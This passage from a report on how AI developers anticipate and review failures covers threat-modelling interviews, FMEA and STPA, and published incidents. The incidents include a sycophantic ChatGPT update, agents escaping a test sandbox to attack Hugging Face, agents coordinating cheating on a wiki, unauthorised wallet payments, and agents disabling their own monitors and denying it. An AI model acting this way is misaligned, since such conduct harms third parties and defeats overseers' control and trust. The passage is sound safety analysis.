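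One research scientist considered "who is in the room" one of the biggest challenges. The participants mostly meant that a team of Americans would overlook harms in other countries, and that outside experts take time to find and brief. For alignment failures, the missing person may be a colleague, such as the engineer who designed a coding agent's reward. A team that starts by inviting people affected by the product is unlikely to include that engineer.

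The Dutch threat modelling sessions had a similar gap. Developers, a product owner and an architect attended, usually with a facilitator from the security team. Security incident responders were usually too busy to attend. Two participants thought responders would be particularly useful because they know which weaknesses attackers exploit. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be whoever reads the logs of its training runs.

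One participant believed that developers who had seen threat modelling once could do it themselves, apart from a "last 5%" that only security experts notice. That looks optimistic, given how many threats Scandariato's trained students missed. Another participant warned that teams shown a worked example tend to repeat it. A facilitator who presents copied fixes as an example of reward hacking might therefore get a list with no other forms of reward hacking. Showing several different examples would probably help.

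People can also assume that someone else has considered the possible harms. Junior researchers told Do and colleagues that they relied on their supervisors to notice harmful consequences, while some professors believed that ethics courses had prepared the students. In at least one case, supervision did catch a problem early, when an adviser turned down a student's research idea because it had some harmful uses.

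### When the exercise takes place

All 20 computer scientists thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none. Yet 18 had already seen their own work cause such consequences during testing or after release. One had put a prototype online without expecting many visitors, received more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and spent nights repairing it.

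The researchers mostly considered consequences when a form required it. Some relied on university ethics boards, but these boards protect the people who take part in a study, and US rules prevent them from considering wider effects on society. Others considered consequences in grant applications, but one participant pointed out that applicants want to present the impact of their work in a good light.

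Conference papers provide a written record of this kind of foresight. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a time required every submission to include a section on broader impact, and later replaced this with a checklist. Do and colleagues, summarising earlier analyses of these statements, report that authors rarely said who was responsible for preventing harm. Those who did usually called for action without taking responsibility themselves. One interviewee observed that the statements make researchers think about consequences when they write up a study, which is too late to change its design. Another doubted that reviewers gave the statements much weight.

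The statements are a weak test of what researchers can foresee, because the people writing them had little to gain from being thorough. They could still be used to measure recall, by taking papers that later caused known problems and counting how many of those problems appear in their statements. For alignment failures, the relevant papers would be those that introduced new training methods.

The Dutch organisations also held their exercises late. Participants agreed that threat modelling should start early and continue as the software changes, but security teams were working through a backlog of high-risk applications. Most of these were already in use, by which point some design problems were very hard to fix. The teams also rarely returned to a finished threat model. A one-off threat model is a bigger problem for the coding agent than for a payroll system, because retraining can soon put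 it out of date. Microsoft's rule about updating an assessment before each release stage would catch some of these changes, but a retrained model can behave differently without any new use or release stage.

### Who owns the list and who can delay a launch

Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but some teams never ask for a review when it is optional. The people who identified risks often worked outside the product team and could not order changes, while product teams earned credit for launching. An ethics analyst told Rismani and colleagues that product teams were hard to persuade because ethics work brings in no revenue and may delay a launch. Some fixes would have taken months or years, and there were no clear guidelines on which ones could wait.

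At the Dutch organisations, the development team normally had to follow up its own list, and the follow-up depended on the product owner's priorities. One product owner did not find the results "exciting enough". Most participants opposed making the ethics work compulsory because they expected teams to tick boxes and stop writing down awkward findings. Nahar and colleagues saw similar box-ticking in a team that filled in its templates after the work was done, to satisfy clients. Do and colleagues cite research in which AI ethics checklists obscured who was responsible, and in which practitioners found them too abstract or ignored them.

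A separate test can make a list of risks harder to ignore. Several Dutch organisations followed threat modelling with penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. These tests tended to find problems that the team had listed but not fixed. For the coding agent, someone outside the product team could take the entry "The agent may alter tests", have the agent make several hundred repairs, and count the test files it altered. The product owner may still decide to launch, but would know the count when deciding.

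Rules differ in how readily they allow a launch with a known problem. If a system missed its release criteria for human oversight, Microsoft's 2022 Standard required the team to consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until it could close it. This recorded the problem but did not necessarily stop the release. Under the European code, a company may not proceed until it judges the risks acceptable, and at least one executive who monitors those risks must have no responsibility for research or product development. This separates the person who checks the risks from the person who wants to launch, which the interviews suggest is badly needed. But the company still sets its own criteria, and it can launch even when people voice doubts, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

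### How practitioners received FMEA and STPA

Rismani and colleagues also described failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to their participants, using a car tyre and a new surgical technique as examples. They explained each method for about five minutes and discussed it for ten. Participants strongly agreed that both would bring useful structure to work that many of them found disorganised. Several liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose.

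They also saw practical obstacles. A product manager thought companies would need to hire a new type of person and change what they reward engineers for. FMEA seemed more familiar, and many wanted evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it. Google has had trouble getting its own engineers to use STPA, which suggests that these concerns were justified.

A more technical objection was to the first step of an FMEA, which is to list what each part does. A research scientist pointed out that a large model's functions are spread across the network without boundaries between them. Another suggested listing the steps of development instead, such as collecting data, training and evaluation. This would suit the coding agent, because the reward would have its own row. The suggestion came from a discussion of social and ethical risks, where a typical failure participants named was a chatbot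 responding badly to people from poorer postcodes. Researchers can learn in fifteen minutes whether people like a method, but they learn almost nothing about which failures people would find with it.

### Whether the exercises prevent harm

Some Dutch participants said threat modelling had prevented a specific ransomware attack. They had analysed a product before buying it and set security requirements as a result. Their account is plausible, but an interviewer cannot check what would have happened without the analysis.

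The Dutch cyber security agency that sponsored the study also supplied the contacts, and everyone interviewed had a security role. People whose job is to promote threat modelling will tend to think well of it, so their complaints about poor follow-up, which they had no obvious reason to exaggerate, are more convincing than their success stories. The computer scientists who admitted that they did not think ahead are convincing for the same reason.

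A company could learn more by saving the first version of each list, recording which entries led to a test or a change, and comparing the list with later incidents. The European code may help, since its signatories must track serious incidents and the key decisions in their risk assessments. Researchers could see from these records which failures a company foresaw, but to estimate how many it prevented, they would also need similar products whose teams had skipped the exercise.

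### Building on another company's model

The team in the running example trains its own coding agent. Suppose it paid another company for access to a model and added only instructions and tools. It would still know its customers and their data, so it could list application harms as well as before, but it would no longer know what the model was rewarded for in training. In its FMEA, it could only guess why the agent alters tests. In its STPA, it could not list the unsafe ways of rewarding the agent. Even with the same people and the same method, the team's list would probably shift towards application harms.

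None of the three interview studies compared teams that train models with teams that buy them, so the evidence for this shift is indirect. Participants in the study by Verreydt and colleagues found that some suppliers gave much less security documentation than others, and that fixing a threat with a supplier's help could require support tickets, long email exchanges and phone calls. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) reports that people assessing one use of AI have to gather information from separate assessments of its models, systems and algorithms. If the model is bought, they also have to gather another company's documents.

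The European code only partly fills the gap. A signatory must describe a model's training method and data to the EU's AI Office, but it only has to publish a summary of its risk report, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The code encourages companies to share information with those who build on their models, but lets them protect commercially sensitive information, which could easily include details of a reward. The coding agent's team might therefore read that the model poses little risk of a catastrophic cyberattack but not learn whether it games tests.

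Large buyers can investigate for themselves. Microsoft states in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that it reviewed every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it offers OpenAI's models to customers. A small team can at least run the test with a planted fix, which requires no knowledge of how the model was trained. It can also ask the supplier narrow questions, such as whether the reward depended on tests alone and which shortcuts the developers saw. The team should rerun its tests whenever the supplier replaces the model, even if its own product has not changed.

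### Separate exercises for products and alignment

The interview studies do not report whether product teams and alignment researchers work together, but company and regulatory documents suggest that they often follow separate procedures. At Microsoft, products go through the Responsible AI Standard, while a separate Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control and other dangers from the most advanced models. Microsoft designed the Standard's model requirements to match that framework, so teams that build such models should deal with both sets of concerns. The European code also covers models and leaves the products built on them to other rules.

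Product reviews and frontier safety reviews can both miss everyday reward hacking, such as a coding agent altering a test in one repair out of a hundred. A product team asks who might suffer if the agent writes a faulty repair, but reviewers who think mainly about users and uses may never ask whether it alters tests. A frontier safety team asks whether the model could escape control or help with a serious attack, and an occasional altered test is too minor for that review.

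Microsoft's new threat modelling for agents could close some of this gap. Workshops on it drew more than 3,000 engineers, and the risks it covers include tool misuse and agents gaining permissions they should not have. An agent that rewrites tests could come under tool misuse, provided engineers do not assume that only attackers misuse tools. Vocabulary was already a problem in 2022, when a product manager told Rismani and colleagues that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. For the coding agent, a joint meeting would take little effort. The product team would bring its list of harms, an engineer would bring the reward and a sample of training logs, and together they could ask which listed harms the agent might cause while scoring well.

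## Failures that passed pre-release review

Developers sometimes publish accounts of their own failures, and the better ones record what staff knew beforehand. Readers can then tell whether nobody anticipated the failure or someone warned of it and the warning was later lost. OpenAI has published several detailed accounts, so its models appear in most of the cases below. This doesn't mean they fail more often than other companies' models.

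### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see a problem, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from those days, in which ChatGPT endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and insisted to another that they were a divine messenger.

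OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the release, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company does not say whether those discussions were precise enough for testers to know where to look.

Pre-release testing did not follow up on the warning. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users' views, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The experts who tried the model by hand were not told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

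The A/B test had a less obvious weakness because it compared versions partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the developers had just added to the training reward. A model whose fault was that it had learned to win approval would do well in this test because of that fault. The coding agent's team would make the same mistake if it judged the finished agent only by whether its repairs passed the tests.

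OpenAI then had a second chance to catch the problem, when some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. It had to weigh their impressions against good test results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. Three months after the update, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for outsiders to verify them.

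Participants in an anticipatory exercise held in March 2025 would probably have listed "ChatGPT may flatter users", a risk staff had already identified. It would have helped more if they had also asked whether a flattering model would fail any of the planned tests, because it would have passed them all.

### An application harm that the same review missed

OpenAI also admits that it had paid too little attention to how people used ChatGPT. Many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, a use the company had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The resulting harm is an application harm, because anyone who knows that lonely or ill people confide in a chatbot can infer, without knowing anything about its reward, that some will come to depend on it or follow bad advice.

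As with sycophancy, researchers were already working on emotional reliance, but no release test covered it. Designers using value-sensitive design (VSD) might well have noticed the new use by interviewing users, but someone would still have had to turn that finding into a test.

The two failures are related, since a flattering model gives worse personal advice. They are weak evidence about which kind is more likely to be caught. But the case counts against the idea that a harm is safely dealt with once it is obvious.

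### A model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model often looked for a way round restrictions that blocked it, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour.

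In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to the company's chat application, but the competition's instructions were to submit publicly. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then submitted publicly. Staff quickly withdrew the entry, but other competitors had already seen it and used its method in later records. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised part of its activity from an automated check, but described this in its comments to the user.

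The tests had missed this partly because their tasks were too short. The existing safeguards also checked actions one at a time, and a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can miss similar failures when a team examines each part separately.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can interrupt it. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over several weeks.

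It is hard to say at which stage this failure was missed, because OpenAI calls the behaviour novel but does not mention in its account what anyone had predicted. Limited access worked as a last check, though not a perfect one, because the company found the problem before any customer used the model but after the public submission.

### A test that became the hazard

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators found that agents in its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

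The tests measured how well models could attack software, so that OpenAI could decide which safeguards a release would need. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, which engineers had tested beforehand. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages, reached the internet and compromised systems at both companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigated at OpenAI's request. Their joint report (METR and Redwood Research, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents were on the unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

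Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to an update the company gave during the investigation (OpenAI, 2026). An ethics exercise held just before a launch would therefore have come too late, and one that covered only planned products would have left this model out. The exercise needed to analyse the test itself.

OpenAI knew that agents cheat and had invested heavily in finding and fixing the ways they do it, but it had not prepared for agents with separate tasks to work together. Investigators later found that this had happened in rare cases during training. OpenAI also had not given the agents a good way to give up. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

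A team that had predicted cheating would probably have predicted the wrong kind, in which agents break into other systems to find the answers. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents had worked out how to produce answers within hours of finding each other. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform that check, so the attack did not raise their scores. This fits the earlier distinction between foreseeing a class of failure and foreseeing an instance.

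Warnings were also lost at the last stage. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the internal service they were using. Engineers rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. The people leading that repair did not know that agents had been cooperating, although someone on another OpenAI team did.

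OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

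The last change addresses rewards for cheating during training, a cause the coding agent's team would recognise. In one training run, OpenAI's agents increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts, and some of the cheating earned rewards. One agent that had to recreate a software package gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, much as the coding agent does when it copies a published fix.

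Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) could have led analysts to some of these problems if they had applied it to the test set-up. Analysts using STPA routinely check whether an action could last too long, and an agent working on an impossible task is an obvious example. The data flow diagrams used in STRIDE would have shown that supposedly isolated agents could all write to one shared service. Both problems are much easier to spot after the incident than before it.

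### Cases that surfaced months later

From mid-May, other OpenAI agents used a nearly dormant German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they made more than 15,000 edits over about two months. When moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Independent researchers uncovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it only after a news report in September. In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it considered the incident similar to ones it had already shared. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff had foreseen such behaviour or when they first noticed it.

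Later that month the company introduced a procedure for tracking and disclosing misalignment. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes the first six reports, and by mid-October there were 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most of the incidents had happened in May or June, but that the company discovered or disclosed them months later.

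Two of these cases show that a team can run a test without noticing what happened in it. In June a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family completed a test task by paying with a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was allowed. OpenAI found the payment in September, when GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. In the other case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had denied it access. An automated grader checked the model's answers but did not consistently flag how it had obtained them. A team that looked only at scores would have missed the evidence of misbehaviour in both records.

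More monitoring does not completely solve the problem either. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two incidents from October, both during ordinary coding work at OpenAI. One agent, told not to send chat messages, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Another removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then denied it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and could not tell whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade oversight.

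Under either explanation, the coding agent's team should treat its log of the agent's commands as a safeguard that the agent might damage. The log needs its own row in the FMEA and should run somewhere the agent cannot change.

### How common are such reports?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. An AI grader scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involved some of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

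The count of 44 incidents is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the most interesting cases, which make up 18 of the 44. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards. A company that published nothing would add no cases to this group, however badly its agents behaved. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

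In the 44 cases it collected, METR found no agent that had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and it concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. The October incidents at OpenAI make that conclusion less reassuring for newer models.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for misbehaviour in products that people were already using. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and they also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction without hiding it. Their software collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. All the posts mentioned AI and contained an image or a link to a shared conversation. The numbers then fell at each step:

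| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a quick AI screening judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

In the highest-scoring incident, the maintainer of a widely used software library rejected an agent's proposed change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming the maintainer. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which contained no request for anything like that.

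Most of the incidents, 516 of 698, were much less clear-cut. They scored exactly 5, which under the scoring rules means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. The researchers tried to filter out forged screenshots and ordinary errors but accept that some reports may not be authentic. In a check on 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

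Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while the number of possibly relevant posts rose by a factor of only 1.7. More discussion of the subject therefore does not explain the whole increase. The rest could come from people using more agents or giving them longer tasks. Nobody knows how many agent sessions there were in those months, so the study cannot provide a rate of incidents per session.

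The study also cannot show why the behaviour got past pre-release review. The products were in use, so it had evidently passed whatever review they received, but the screenshots don't show whether the developer had never thought of the failure, had tested for it and seen nothing, or had accepted a low rate of it. The study does suggest that databases built from news reports omit many such incidents, so tools such as RiskLens that search those databases for precedents may miss them.

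### Failures that review stopped

In the clearest published success, the Qwen Team found that its coding agent was gaming tests and stopped nearly all of this behavior. OpenAI's pause of its long-running model is a partial success. In both cases, people confirmed the failure by watching a model at work, although the Qwen Team had to know what to look for.

Discussion alone has prevented harm from at least one application. In the study by Do and colleagues, an adviser rejected a student's idea before anyone built it.

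A less certain example is Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. The blogger thezvi quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. The company may well have removed some failures in that time, but it has not identified any. When it released Astra in September, its own researchers and outside experts warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The agent that removed its monitor in October, and denied having done so, was running on GPT-6 Astra.

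### The cases by stage

"Not known" in the table means that the published accounts do not settle the question.

| Case | Kind | Named beforehand? | Precise enough to test? | Tested for? | Acted on in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters its users | Both | Yes | Not known | No | No, despite some testers' doubts |
| Users depend on ChatGPT for personal advice | Application harm | Yes, by researchers | Not known | No | No |
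| Long-running model works round restrictions | Alignment failure | Not known | Not known | Not on long tasks | Before customers had access, but after a public submission |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Alignment failure | Cheating, yes; cooperation, not known | In part | The sandbox, yes; the agents' reasoning, no | No, despite warnings in May and June |
| Agents take over a wiki | Alignment failure | Not known | Not known | Not known | No |
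| Model pays from a stranger's wallet | Alignment failure | Not known | Not known | It happened in a test, but nobody noticed | No |
| Qwen's coding agent games its tests | Alignment failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In cases documented well enough to judge, people had usually identified at least the general problem beforehand, but they hadn't tested for it or had ignored a warning. The Uber crash that Raji and Dobbe describe is similar.

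This pattern is tentative because many entries are unknown. Developers usually begin their accounts with the incident. They explain what the tests missed but seldom include what staff had written down beforehand, so readers can't tell a failure nobody had thought of from one somebody mentioned once in a meeting. Frontier model developers also employ alignment researchers, and a small product team without them might well miss the same failures at the first stage.

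### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This bias affects every judgement in the table, including the suggestion that STPA could have helped at OpenAI.

Commentators on the 2026 incidents differed on how surprising the failures were. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi found the long-running model's failures not exactly unexpected. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, describes the opposite reaction to a different incident. Both wrote afterwards, when hindsight makes failures seem more predictable, so the investigator's admission of surprise is more convincing than thezvi's lack of it.

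Warnings also look clearer once people know which one mattered. If the alert of 27 June was one of 50 similar alerts that quarter and the other 49 were harmless, stopping the tests every time would have meant 49 needless interruptions and one useful one. That may still be worthwhile when the alternative is a break-in at another company, and OpenAI accepts some needless interruptions under its 30-minute rule. But without the number of false alarms, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff were careless or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

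The same caution applies to one of OpenAI's more encouraging findings. In late August, the company reported that its "currently deployed" monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This refers to the system it had by then. OpenAI had also used lessons from the investigation to make its review monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor tuned on an incident should do well on that incident, so the result may overstate how much the July version would have caught, or how well any version will do on something new.

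Records from before a failure would help most in judging whether staff could have foreseen it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, complains that the company's technical report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. If OpenAI published its test plan and any accompanying list of risks, readers could check what staff had expected. A company could also give its original documents to engineers who have not heard about an incident and ask them to rate the likelihood of the real failure and several invented ones. If they rated the real one no more likely than the others, the documents probably did not make it foreseeable.

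### Failures that nobody publishes

Failures caught in review usually go unreported, so the public record can make reviews look much less effective than they are. At a hypothetical company, reviews catch 80 out of 100 failures, and the company publishes four of those. The other 20 reach the public, and journalists or users expose 15 of them. The public record then contains 19 failures, 15 of which (79%) got past review. A reader would conclude from this record that the reviews miss about 79% of failures, although the actual rate is 20%.

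Failures that passed review can also stay hidden, which distorts the record in the opposite direction. Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside data showed OpenAI's agents had affected more websites than the company had described in detail. Agents had requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The wiki incident became public only because anyone could see the edits.

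Outside investigators can fill only some of these gaps. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the week from 7 to 13 July. The May and June warnings came before that week, so the evidence that staff missed them comes mainly from OpenAI. The company has little reason to invent such an admission, but it may have left out others.

The bias probably differs between alignment failures and application harms. Developers use system cards to describe some of the alignment failures they catch, which is how 21 of Anthropic's cases entered METR's catalogue. They have much less reason to announce that a product review removed an unfair feature. Application harms that review stopped are therefore likely to be the least visible of all, and published cases are not enough to determine which kind of failure review catches more often.

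The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To show how well review works, the same records would also have to include failures that a team caught before release, with when and how it found them. For the coding agent, the entry could be one line: "Copied fixes: predicted in March, found in the logs in April, project histories cleaned before launch."

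## Tests that forecast misbehaviour by running the model

The Qwen Team and OpenAI watched a model at work to confirm the failures they stopped. A developer can also use this kind of observation to forecast misbehaviour, by running a candidate model on the sort of work that users will give it, counting how often it misbehaves, and expecting a similar rate after release. Nobody has to imagine the failure beforehand, though a person or a program still has to recognise it when it appears. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT and compares the company's forecasts with what the models later did.

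### Replaying real conversations

Most safety tests start from a failure that someone has already named. Testers write or collect prompts likely to provoke it, but the results reveal little about other failures, or about how often this one will happen in ordinary use. Models can also recognise many of these prompts as tests. In deployment simulation, OpenAI's researchers use real conversations instead:

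1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after a message from the user, which removes the old reply and everything that followed.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and write fixed instructions for a grading model. The share of replies that the grader marks as misbehaviour is the forecast.
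5. If the company releases the model, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user once asked ChatGPT to check a tax calculation. The researchers delete the old answer, give the new model the same request, and see whether it falsely claims to have looked up a tax rate.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the main results apply to ordinary chat. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some involving disallowed content, such as hate speech, and others involving misaligned actions, such as deceiving the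 user about tool use.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

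The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One was OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This set covers only disallowed content. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

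Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had scored zero on the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to nine correct cases out of ten against seven for the challenging prompts. Disallowed content is also mostly a matter of application harm, since anyone can guess that people will ask a chatbot for it. The simulation's 84% accuracy on large changes across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour is more relevant to alignment.

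The other simple method was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than this assumption. It was closer to the true rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour: eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only three of the other nine. A developer can't know before a release which rates will change, so they can't use the simulation only for those. But a developer who assumes no change will never predict a rise, and warning of rises is the main reason to make a forecast.

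One of the inaccurate forecasts was for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, the application harm that OpenAI had failed to test for in 2025. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, close to the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real product. Replaying one reply at a time also seems poorly suited to a dependence that develops over many conversations, although simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

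### Calculator hacking

The new kind of misbehaviour credited to the method is "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. In this form of reward hacking, the model used its web browser as a calculator and misled the user by presenting this as a search. The researchers' automated auditor found the behaviour when they ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release.

This result is encouraging because calculator hacking is hard to imagine in advance. A team holding a pre-mortem might well write "The model will game its reward", but would probably not predict that it would open a browser to do arithmetic. However, the researchers ran this simulation after the release, when they already knew about the behaviour, which was fairly common. One such success provides little evidence about how many new failures the auditor would miss.

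Finding the behaviour also did not make its rate easy to forecast. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2, about 21 times as often. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, which separates errors caused by an unrealistic simulation from errors caused by changes in what users ask. They concluded that the unrealistic simulation was the main cause, and that with a perfectly realistic one their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could remove much of the problem, but until then a developer deciding on a launch would still have to allow for the occasional forecast that is far too low.

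### What a rare failure means at scale

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At an assumed 100 million messages a day, the number of cases would be:

100,000,000 / 200,000 = 500 a day

A failure could therefore happen 500 times a day and still be barely measurable in the simulation. This hardly matters if the failure is a clumsy answer, but it matters a great deal if it is advice to stop taking a vital medicine.

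A new kind of failure has to occur more often to be discovered than a known one does to be measured. Williams and colleagues calculated that their search of GPT-5.4's real conversations would almost certainly find any new misalignment that occurred in at least one reply in 35,000, or about 2,900 times a day at the same volume. They found none. The calculation assumes that the auditor notices anything that appears ten or more times among roughly 700,000 replies, but nobody has shown that it does.

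If a failure occurs once in ten million messages, a simulation of a million messages has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. At 100 million messages a day, the failure would still happen ten times a day. The researchers suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and then correcting the estimate for this choice. Someone has to decide which conversations are risky, so the developer again relies partly on foresight.

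### Agents with simulated tools

Unlike a chat reply, an agent's commands can delete data. A realistic test of the coding agent has to include the customer's files, the test program and perhaps the internet. If the agent has live access to these, it could do real damage during the test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had such an accident in 2026. It gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

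OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent enters a command, this model writes the result that the command would probably have produced. Williams and colleagues gave the simulator four aids: the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. They showed a third model one real and one simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. The third model picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all four.

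OpenAI used 120,000 sessions in which its employees had worked with GPT-5.4 to simulate how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company. In the simulations, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 itself, the rates were close to those in its real sessions, which is good evidence that the simulated tools were realistic. This match is weaker evidence that forecasts for a new model are accurate, because the record of the original session helps less when the new model does the task differently.

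### Alignment audits

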